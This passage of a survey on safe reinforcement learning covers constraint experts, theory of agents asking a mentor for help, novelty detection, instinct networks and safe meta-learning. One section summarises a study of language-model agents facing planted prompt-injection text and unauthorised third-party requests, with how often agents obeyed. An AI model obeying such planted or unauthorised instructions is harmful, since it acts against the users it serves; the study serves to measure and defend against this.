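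The study compared this design with a variant that used a single network to make the estimate for all constraints together. To score safety, the study divided each cost by its limit and took the largest result, so a score above 1 means the agent broke at least one limit. The policy with costs of 9 and 0 against limits of 5 would score 1.8. The averages below cover ten tasks, with reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

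| | Average reward | Average safety score | Tasks with every limit met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 85 | 0.94 | 10 of 10 |
| Single network | 77 | 1.48 | 0 of 10 |

Separate experts were safer and more successful than the single network. This is evidence against pooling the prediction, but it doesn't test a single summed cost, because the single network still received a separate allowance for each constraint. If the single network was smaller than the experts combined, the difference in capacity may also have contributed.

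The experts could also learn from recordings that were each safe in only some respects. In a further test, the researchers removed every complete recording that met all the limits, so the agent could no longer copy an entirely safe attempt and had to combine, for instance, the steering from one recording with the speed from another. The full system still met every limit on all 12 tasks, while a version that had the same experts but used a transformer to choose actions did so on five.

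The zero-shot tests changed the three limits by a root-mean-square average of at most 5% on nine tasks, so a single limit could move by up to 8.7% if the other two stayed fixed. The full system met every limit on all nine tasks, while a version without the experts did so on two. The study tested changes of up to 15% on only one task, in which a drone flies in a circle, and the full system again stayed within its limits.

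These are small changes to familiar constraints. A fourth kind of constraint, such as a limit on noise, would need recorded noise costs and an expert trained on them. The router and the action network would also need retraining, since both take a fixed number of allowances.

### Several hazards at once

Handling each hazard separately can fail if hazards interact. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, examined this with 16 language models acting as agents in simulated apps for email, payments and other everyday uses. They did not train the models, so their results describe how existing agents behave and do not establish which way of learning about hazards works best.

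The study added four hazards to 618 tasks:

- Authority: someone other than the user, such as a contact, asks for a change to the task.
- Injection: text planted in a record asks the agent to do something unrelated.
- Boundary: a message invites the agent to change something in an app that the task does not involve.
- Fault: an action such as a payment returns an error that does not show whether it went through, so repeating it without checking may pay twice.

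Each task had a version without hazards, a separate version for each hazard that suited it, and a version with all of those hazards together. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| | Clean | Authority | Injection | Boundary | Fault | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 69.5 | 37.7 | 62.8 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 31.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6 | 45.6 | 93.7 | 53.2 | 96.2 | 56.0 |
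| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 28.9 | 18.9 |

Resistance to one hazard did not imply resistance to another. Claude Fable 5.1 lost almost nothing to injection or faults but about half its successes to authority, while Qwen3.5 27B lost the most to faults. Authority and injection are both unauthorised requests in text, yet when the request reached the agent, the models obeyed it in 46.2% of runs for authority and 19.5% for injection. Results also varied within a single class, with the models losing 3.6% of their previous successes to injection by email and 24.3% to injection by text message. Whatever the models had learned about suspicious requests did not work as one general rule.

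The four separate drops add up to 67.3 percentage points, but all the hazards together caused a drop of 38.2 points. Lia and Roy Dipta suggest that different hazards often spoil the same tasks. Fixing one hazard may therefore recover fewer tasks than its separate drop implies, because another hazard would still spoil some of them.

Of the failure modes in the combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Roy Dipta call this share an upper bound on true interactions between hazards, because they could not always observe the underlying outcome. Chance may also explain some of it, since a model can fail in one run and succeed in another under the same conditions. Still, passing a separate test for each hazard is weak evidence that an agent is safe when the hazards occur together.

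Four of the models, including Claude Fable 5.1, completed more tasks when all the hazards were present than when authority was the only one. Perhaps seeing several odd requests together made these models more cautious about each one. If so, they have some general sense of danger that a single plausible request does not trigger, but the pass rates alone are not enough to show this.

### Leaving out a whole class

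Researchers could compare the designs directly by removing a whole hazard class from training. In HazardWorld, for example, they could remove grass from every training map, delete every sentence about it, and then make grass dangerous in the test. HazardWorld and CORMA instead tested agents on kinds of constraint that the agents had seen in training.

The test would need two versions, one with no warning and one with a sentence forbidding grass. In the first, an agent could avoid grass only because it resembled a known hazard or was new. In the second, the agent could also use what it had learned about language. HazardWorld's original interpreter would probably handle the sentence poorly, since the word "grass" would be missing from its training sentences. A pre-trained language model would already have learned the word, but it would still need a description of the agent's situation that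 mentioned grass.

The unwarned version would also need a harmless new terrain, such as sand, as a control. An agent that avoids both grass and sand may be avoiding anything new. An agent that crosses the sand but avoids the grass must have used some feature that distinguishes them, and researchers could change that feature to test whether it is related to danger.

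## What similarity between situations can guarantee

Testing an agent on a hazard class left out of its training would show how that agent treats one unfamiliar danger, whereas a theorem can cover every hazard that fits its assumptions, including hazards nobody has thought of. Those assumptions must be strong, because without any assumptions an agent can only guess whether an untried action is safe.

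### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 on every later step. The other leads to Hell, where it earns 0 forever, and no path connects the two. A second world looks the same, but each action leads to the other place. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

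No learner can do well in both worlds, because it gets only one trial and so cannot learn by trial and error. If it picks the first action with probability $p$, it goes to Hell with probability $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, so in at least one of them the probability is at least one half.

Learning theorists measure such failures by regret, the expected reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent. Over $T$ steps, an agent that goes to Hell has a regret of $T-1$. An algorithm counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per step tends to zero. In the Heaven or Hell example, an algorithm's worst-case regret is at least $(T-1)/2$, so its average regret per step does not tend to zero.

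*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier version of the problem, in which one action leads into a trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Most theory avoids the problem of permanent errors. Some results assume that the agent restarts after each episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A third group compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped in a bad state gets a perfect score, since nothing it could do there would earn more. If errors are permanent, the agent needs either prior knowledge of the danger or someone to ask.

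### Borrowing an answer from a similar state

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor, such as a human driver in a self-driving car. When the agent asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. One question is enough to solve Heaven or Hell. But if the agent asked at every step, the mentor would be doing the whole task, so the number of questions must also grow more slowly than $T$.

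To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, introduced the assumption that permits this, local generalisation. They describe each state by $n$ numbers. Write $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's action in state $s$, and $\mu_t(s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. Local generalisation requires a constant $L$ such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

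$$\left|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

Both terms on the left describe what happens in state $s$. In one the agent does what the mentor would do there, and in the other it uses the answer the mentor gave in $s'$. If $L$ is 0.5 and the states are 0.1 apart, using the answer from $s'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.05.

The mentor's actions may still change abruptly between similar situations, as when the best route past a pillar switches from the left side to the right. Local generalisation limits the harm from borrowing an action from a similar situation, so it can hold despite some of the abrupt changes that make safe behaviour hard to imitate. In this example, going left is just as safe even when going right is slightly shorter.

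The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total shortfall in safety compared with the mentor, not just its average shortfall per step, to tend to zero as $T$ grows. The algorithm can meet this requirement because it takes $T$ as an input and acts more cautiously on longer runs.

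### Why similarity is not enough by itself

An agent with a mentor and local generalisation can still cause a catastrophe. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that any algorithm is almost certain to cause one in the worst case if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than $T$, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the states between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without breaking local generalisation, and an answer in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

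With $L = 1$, 10,000 sections and states drawn at random, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest. Over a million steps, its expected number of catastrophes would be about 11 if it could carry on after each one, and its chance of surviving the whole run is about 0.001%.

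The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn from a limited number of answers. For example, a policy of braking whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance is simple enough, while one that switches at 10,000 unrelated points is in practice too complex.

### When the agent asks

The algorithm in the 2025 paper combines an ordinary learner with a test of familiarity. Each step of its simplest concrete form works as follows.

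1. The learner proposes an action. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. The agent searches its stored states for the nearest one in which the mentor gave that same action.
3. If the nearest such state is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ away, or none exists, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the state with the answer.
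4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps it also asks the mentor in order to update the learner's weights.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, the state is the distance to it, and the threshold is 2 metres. The mentor has coasted at 28 metres and braked at 20. At 21 metres the learner proposes coasting. The nearest state where the mentor coasted is 7 metres away, so the learner asks the mentor. If it had proposed braking, the nearest state where the mentor braked would have been 1 metre away, and the car would have braked without asking.

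The car can still make mistakes. At 27 metres it may coast because the mentor did so at 28, even if the mentor would have started braking at 27.5. But the mistake is cheap, because local generalisation caps its cost at $L\varepsilon$. If the learner makes $M$ wrong proposals on average, the total added risk is at most

$$L \times \varepsilon \times M.$$

A smaller threshold makes each mistake cheaper but increases the number of questions, since the stored answers have to cover the space more finely.

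### The bounds and their assumptions

Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and let the agent ask roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ random questions. The number of wrong proposals then grows roughly as $T^{1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying this number by $\varepsilon$ gives a total added risk of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows.

Avoiding catastrophe is not the same as doing a task well, and the 2024 paper left the combination as an open problem. The 2025 paper solves it. Since the algorithm never observes how dangerous each action is, its guarantee has to hold for every pattern of danger that fits the mentor's policy and local generalisation, including patterns in which standing still is fatal. An agent that meets this requirement must follow the mentor closely, and so it also earns nearly as much reward. A slip can leave it in a worse position for the rest of the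 run, which costs at most $T$ in reward, so the bound on regret is roughly $T$ times the bound on added risk:

$$\text{regret} = O\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

$$\text{questions} = O\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \frac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right).$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits, $d$ measures the complexity of the mentor's policy class, and $\sigma$ measures how evenly the states are spread. The bounds rest on these assumptions:

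- The mentor answers whenever asked and follows one fixed policy, which belongs to a class the agent knows in advance.
- The policy class has a finite VC dimension $d$. This is the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. For the class "brake when the obstacle is closer than $x$ metres" it is one, because no such rule brakes at 30 metres and coasts at 20.
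- The states are not too concentrated. No set of states may have more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under some fixed baseline distribution. If the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, the states may come in any order and the $1/\sigma$ terms disappear.
- The transition probabilities satisfy local generalisation. Using the mentor's answer from a state at distance $\delta$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\delta$.
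- The agent observes the whole state and computes distances exactly.

The theorem covers problems with two actions, and a standard extension covers more actions. The agent does not need to know $L$ or observe any rewards, and it never restarts. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor crashes on one trip in a hundred, an agent that does equally badly has no regret.

The theorem can cover a new kind of hazard, such as a live cable on the floor. If the cable puts the agent in a state far from all its stored answers, the agent asks the mentor before it moves. It then stays safe because it noticed that the state was unfamiliar and the mentor knows about cables.

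### Treating every state as a separate case

Earlier guarantees for irreversible environments did not use similarity. In Kosoy's method, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and its advisor. It follows the best policy under one hypothesis for a while, but lets the advisor act whenever any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the intended action. The advisor must avoid all traps and have some minimum chance of taking the best action. The agent can eventually outperform such an advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches its mentor's level.

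Kosoy's bounds use a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a fixed number of steps, so $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective length of the run. Regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of handovers as $H^{1/4}$. For $H = 10{,}000$, these are 1,000 and 10 before constant factors. But the constants can be large, because the regret bound grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5.

Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the agent request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. For a large class of environments with irreversible actions, they prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with only about $\log T$ requested transitions. Plaut and colleagues (2024) object that both quantities can grow linearly in $T$ in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

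Both methods require a finite number of states, and Plaut and colleagues describe both regret bounds as growing linearly with that number, although Kosoy's theorem gives a bound in terms of the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states to future work. Linear growth corresponds to learning each case separately. A second lava cell in the five-by-five grid would raise the number of arrangements from 13,800 to 151,800 and make such a bound 11 times as large, even though the rule for avoiding lava would stay the same. If states are described by continuous measurements, there are infinitely many of them and the bound is useless.

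With local generalisation, the bound does not depend on the number of states. But the finite-state results have better rates where they apply. Maillard and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, while Plaut and colleagues obtain $T^{3/4}$ at best. Similarity may offer no advantage in a small environment that an agent can learn state by state.

### The cost of dimension

Guarantees based on similarity weaken when it takes many numbers to describe a state, because the possible states are harder to cover. Covering a unit cube in $n$ dimensions with cells 0.1 wide takes $10^n$ cells, which is 100 in two dimensions and a million in six. A state in the lava grid can be described with six numbers, two each for the robot, the goal and the lava. The table shows how the exponent in the bounds affects a run of a million steps, with all constants set to 1.

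| Dimensions $n$ | Cells 0.1 wide | Exponent $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$ | $T^{\text{exponent}}$ | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.750 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.833 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.929 | 373,000 | 37% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.955 | 534,000 | 53% |

The bound allows questions on about 3% of steps with one dimension and on more than half with ten. This share falls as runs get longer, but extremely slowly in high dimensions. Reducing it to 10% takes $10^{2n+2}$ steps, which is 10,000 for $n = 1$ and $10^{22}$ for $n = 10$. A robot making ten decisions a second would need about 32 trillion years to complete $10^{22}$ steps.

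The threshold for treating states as familiar also loosens as $n$ grows. For a million steps, it is a distance of 0.001 if $n = 1$ but 0.28 if $n = 10$, so mistakes can be far worse. An image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 colour values, so a bound based on raw pixels would guarantee almost nothing.

These are worst-case bounds, and an agent may visit only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large $n$, and suggest that existing data could replace many of the questions. Danger is not the main reason for the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's earlier bound for infinite state spaces has the same exponent, even though that bound assumes every error is recoverable.

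### Caution without a mentor, and help without a distance

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent without a mentor. The agent can either abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy is beneficial at one familiar point, and its rewards at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs.

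Their algorithm abstains when an input is farther than $\ln T$ from the familiar point, which is about 14 when $T$ is a million steps. Inside this trusted region, it divides the space into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful, so it learns from mistakes that are bad but not ruinous. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than $T$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret from inputs inside the trusted region grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, while inputs outside it add regret in proportion to how often they occur.

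Two negative results limit this approach. An algorithm that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. If every input is far from the familiar point, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$, because it has no safe place to start learning. The method also requires abstaining to be harmless, as it is for a parked robot but not for a car approaching an obstacle at speed.

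An agent can also decide when to ask for help without measuring distance. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor when its estimate of the best value it can still achieve falls to −1 or below. It is competitive with the best mentor to which it gives non-negligible weight, except on about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The exponent does not grow with the state's dimension, but the agent needs a sound estimate of value to decide when to ask.

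### Does the distance match the danger?

Very low and very high blood glucose can both leave a patient confused and drowsy, but low glucose is treated with sugar and high glucose with insulin. Suppose an agent sees mainly the symptoms, and its distance measure places a patient with low glucose 0.05 from one with high glucose. If treating one like the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0.2, then $L$ must be at least 16, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $L$. If the patients look identical to the agent, no value of $L$ can satisfy the condition. A driving agent that cannot observe ice has the same problem.

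In a similar example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, local generalisation might fail for a description that only records size. They respond that the state can be any description of the situation, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state it has asked about, which they consider easier than constructing the description.

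The defence is consistent with the theorem, but it makes the distance measure much of the difficulty. A measure that separates spots of 3 and 3.1 mm has to reflect the jump in risk, so someone must already know about the jump or find a way to learn it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that computing distances exactly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is still an open problem. They also point to a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalisation, even when the mentor policy is simple and the states are well spread. A different assumption could replace local generalisation, but some assumption is necessary.

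Errors in the distance have unequal consequences. If the distance is too large, the agent asks an unnecessary question. If it is too small, the agent acts without asking, and nothing alerts the mentor.

### Experiments with learned measures of novelty

In practice, an agent would probably judge how similar two situations are by the distance between a neural network's internal features for them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how this can fail. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

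Irrelevant features may also obscure a network's useful ones. Measuring distance using only the most relevant features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of new image worsened detection of other kinds, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

These were image classifiers, but the best measure also varies in reinforcement learning. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several detectors. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the training data vary in each direction, scored 0.91 and 0.90 in two tests that broke correlations and 0.84 in one that rescaled the dynamics. A detector based on time-series features had the best score on the rescaled dynamics, 0.92, but scored only 0.84 and 0.79 in the other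 two tests.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such measures make an agent ask for help at the right time. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random positions. The agent often jumped over the coin and kept running right. A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor.

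Asking for help improved performance under every method. But an agent that asked when it was uncertain which action to take usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Deep SVDD, which measures how far an observation lies from the centre of the training data in a learned space, did better, though only as well as asking at random. The agent's requests under this method were not correlated with the appearance of the misplaced coin.

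To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one that received only the original agent's internal features asked less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin. Running right had always been enough during training, so the agent did not need to detect the coin.

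The experiment concerns a missed goal in one game, but an agent could overlook a hazard for the same reason. If its features do not distinguish a live cable from bare floor, the distance between the features of the two will be close to zero, and the agent will step on the cable without asking.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including grids, video games and robot manipulation. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, was among the strongest. Simple measures of the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The scores measured reward minus a penalty for asking, not how often the agent avoided a catastrophe. Asking at random can raise average reward considerably even if the agent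 fails to ask at the one step where it needs help.

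## Learning from many tasks to avoid hazards in the next

An agent without a mentor may still have experience from other tasks. If a new task has similar hazards, that experience can help the agent avoid them from the first episode, before it has learned the task. CARL, the cautious planner that drove the wide car, used varied simulations this way to prepare for unfamiliar dynamics.

### A fixed network that overrides risky actions

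An agent learning a new task tries random actions, and a random action beside a hazard can do harm even if the agent reliably avoided that hazard before. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, added a second network to prevent this. They called it an instinct network, after the inborn fears of animals. The policy network proposes an action $a_P$, while the instinct network outputs an action of its own, $a_I$, and a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The agent carries out the blend

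$$a = m\,a_P + (1-m)\,a_I.$$

At $m = 1$ the policy has full control, and at $m = 0$ the instinct network does. When the agent learns a new task, only the policy network changes.

Grbic and Risi evolved the two networks together. Each of 480 candidate agents had a starting policy, an instinct network and a learning rate. A candidate practised reaching four goals in turn on a flat map with four forbidden areas. Its score rose the closer it got to the goals and fell when it entered a forbidden area. Copies of the best tenth, with small random changes, made up most of the next generation. The copies did not inherit what their parents' policies had learned during practice.

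The evolved agents averaged 0.05 violations while learning to reach a goal, compared with 75.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch. But the goals and forbidden areas were the same as during evolution, so the hazards were not unseen in any of the four senses. Agents evolved without an instinct network were just as safe, at 0.03 violations, but stayed much farther from the goals. The instinct network let the agent learn the task without giving up safety. It depended on the policy that had evolved alongside it, and violations rose to 33.4 when a random policy was used in its place.

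In a follow-up, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) replaced evolution with a procedure that needs less computation and only one training task.

1. A policy learns to reach a goal on a map without hazards.
2. The researchers freeze this policy and add 24 hazard zones. The instinct network, which now also receives the policy's proposed action, learns to keep the robot out of them.
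3. In a new task, the researchers freeze the instinct network and pair it with an untrained policy, which then learns the task.

In the second step, the instinct network's reward is

$$r_I = (1 - 100h)\; m \times 15\,r,$$

where $r$ is the robot's progress towards the goal and $h$ is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere. Taking over completely makes $m$ zero and earns nothing, which discourages needless intervention. Progress through a hazard zone earns a large negative reward. The formula has a flaw, because moving away from the goal inside a hazard zone earns a positive reward. This may have mattered little, since the frozen policy usually headed for the goal.

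Grbic and Risi tested the instinct network on two new tasks with familiar hazards in new places. In one, the robot had to press the correct one of four buttons on a map with eight randomly placed hazards. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a goal. On the button task, the robot collided with hazards a median of 608 times in 64,500 training episodes, or about once per hundred episodes. On the push task, it avoided hazards almost completely. Policies without an instinct network collided far more often on both tasks, even after pre-training among hazards. The robot with the instinct network earned slightly less reward than they did on the button task because it moved more cautiously, but about the same on the push task.

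The method assumes that the hazardous states are the same in every task. The robot had separate distance sensors for hazards, so the instinct network only had to learn that a high reading on those sensors meant danger. A live cable those sensors did not detect would look like empty floor, and the policy could learn to avoid it only after touching it. A frozen instinct network will also keep the robot away from terrain that is dangerous in one task but harmless in the next, as can happen in HazardWorld.

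### A starting policy that adapts in a few steps

Meta-reinforcement learning lets the whole policy change in a new task but prepares it so that small changes are enough. In a common version, based on a method called MAML, training produces starting weights $\theta$. In each task $\tau$ the agent takes a gradient step from $\theta$ to adapted weights $\theta_\tau$. A safe version solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[J_\tau(\theta_\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[J^C_\tau(\theta_\tau)\right] \le d,$$

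where $J_\tau$ is expected reward and $J^C_\tau$ is expected cost. The training loop samples several tasks, adapts to each, measures the adapted policies and adjusts $\theta$ to improve them.

This constraint applies to the policy after adaptation, not to the starting policy that the agent has to use to collect data for the first adaptation step. It also averages over tasks, so it can be met despite a large violation in a rare task, as in domain randomisation. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) proved the first guarantees for this setting in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their bounds on constraint violation get tighter as the tasks become more similar, but they also average over tasks.

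*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee, which covers every policy the agent uses while adapting. The training phase produces a collection of policies instead of one set of starting weights. It samples tasks in simulation until a small set represents nearly all the tasks the agent might meet. It then learns a near-optimal policy for each task in the set and one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In a new task, the agent proceeds as follows.

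1. It starts with the cautious policy.
2. It selects the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward.
3. At the start of each episode it picks the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the cautious policy otherwise. At first $\alpha$ is zero.
4. It compares the reward and cost it observes with the values predicted in training. If they disagree, it discards the candidate, selects the next one and resets $\alpha$ to zero.
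5. If they continue to agree, it raises $\alpha$ towards 1.

With probability at least

$$1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln N,$$

every mixture the agent uses meets the cost limit. Here $N$ is the number of tasks needed to represent nearly all of the task distribution, and $\delta$ is a chosen error level. If $N$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.001, the probability is about 93%.

The guarantee applies to the average over the mixture, not to each episode. A mixture can meet the limit even if one of its policies exceeds it, as in the example of the coin toss between the two lava routes.

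The method also requires a single policy that is safe by some margin in every possible task. No such policy exists if two patients have identical readings but need different doses. $N$ can also grow exponentially with the number of properties that vary, much as guarantees based on similarity weaken when states have many dimensions. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when $N$ is very large.

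The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid in which some moves went in a random direction. The map stayed the same and only the amount of randomness varied, so this tested known hazards under changed dynamics. The best route was a shortcut between two unsafe regions when moves were reliable, and a longer path along the edge when they were not. On ten test tasks, the new method and three others all stayed within the safety limit, but the new method learned faster, losing about half as much reward during learning as the best of the others. Finding a safe starting policy was unusually easy, though, because any policy that was safe at the highest level of randomness was safe at every lower level.

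### Safety at every step

A limit on average cost permits some violations even within a single task. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, instead estimate the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state. This depends on the physical state $x$ and on the agent's belief $b$, the probability it assigns to each possible task:

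$$V(x, b) = \max_\pi\ \Pr\left[\text{every state from now on is safe} \mid x, b\right].$$

In the earlier braking example, the car 15 metres from an obstacle can stop on a dry road but not on ice. If the agent considers the road 90% likely to be dry, its best chance of staying safe is 90%. At 30 metres the car can stop on either surface, so the chance is 100%.

In practice, one network summarises the agent's history as a stand-in for the belief, and another estimates the probability of staying safe. If that estimate is too low for the main policy's proposed action, a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead. Unlike in MAML, all the weights stay fixed in the new task. The theory assumes exact beliefs and probabilities, so it does not guarantee that the learned system is safe.

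Li and colleagues trained a simulated running robot on 100 target speeds and tested it on 30 others, with a safe maximum speed of 1.5 in every task. They report almost no violations. For targets below the maximum, the robot earned about as much reward as an agent with no safety mechanism. For higher targets, it sacrificed reward to stay safe. Because the hazard was the same in training and testing, this result shows safe adaptation to a new task but does not test any of the four kinds of unseen hazard.

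### A fixed network that learns from its own history

In-context reinforcement learning also keeps the network's weights fixed. The network receives a growing record of its observations, actions and rewards over several episodes of the new task, and its behaviour changes as the record grows. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added costs to the record and a budget for each episode. If $R_k$ and $C_k$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$ and $B$ is the budget, the aim is

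$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le B \quad \text{for every episode } k.$$

This limit applies from the first episode, not only after the policy has adapted. The method, SCARED, trains the network by having it play several episodes in each of many tasks. Before every action, the network receives its history and the amount left in its cost budget. Training rewards high returns and penalises only the episodes that go over budget. The penalty grows when the worst episode exceeds the budget and shrinks when that episode stays within it. In a new task, the agent keeps adding to its history as it plays, but training has stopped.

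The tests covered five environments. In a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles, the agent perceived only its own position and had to discover the goal and the obstacles by reaching them. Two simulated robots, Point and Car, faced a similar problem in continuous space. In all three, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing, so the hazards were familiar but their positions came from a different distribution. The other two environments, HalfCheetah and Ant, involved running robots that incurred a cost above a hidden speed limit. The limits used in testing were new but within the training range.

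In all five environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as its history grew. Moeini and colleagues could make it more cautious by lowering the budget, but this also lowered its reward. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget.

SafeMeta, a gradient-based method, earned more reward in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations. The same method stayed safe in Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, where it started with a policy already known to be safe. This suggests that the starting policy matters a great deal, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

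### Checking actions against the remaining budget

SCARED learns to take its budget into account, but nothing checks its individual actions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added such a check. Several networks predict how much cost will follow from an action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q(a)$. With a remaining budget $B_t$, the margin is

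$$b(a) = B_t - \hat Q(a).$$

If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the action's probability by $e^{b(a)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose 3 units of budget remain, and the policy assigns 70% to an action with a predicted cost of 5 and 30% to one with a predicted cost of 2. The first action exceeds the budget by 2, so its probability falls to 24%. For continuous actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the policy and chooses among them using the same factor.

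A theorem limits how far the margin can fall in one step, given the errors in the predictions. The theorem does not guarantee safety over a whole episode, partly because the shield can still choose an action predicted to exceed the budget.

The tests used the same five kinds of environment, and the training and test tasks differed in the same kinds of ways. The table gives the change relative to SCARED alone, averaged over a range of budgets.

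| Environment | Change in reward (%) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | +54.4 | −44.1 |
| Point | +36.3 | −2.1 |
| Car | +10.1 | −1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1 | −81.3 |
| Ant | +31.0 | −74.2 |

HalfCheetah was the only case in which the shield gave up reward for safety. Kwon and colleagues suggest that large prediction errors there made the shield too cautious. For Point and Car, the shield had a higher cost than SCARED in the first episodes, but later its cost was about 25% lower for Point and about 20% lower for Car. The higher early cost probably offset most of the later reduction, which would explain why the averages in the table barely changed. Most violations occurred when the budget was close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to make the agent exceed it.

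### Imitating an agent that learns

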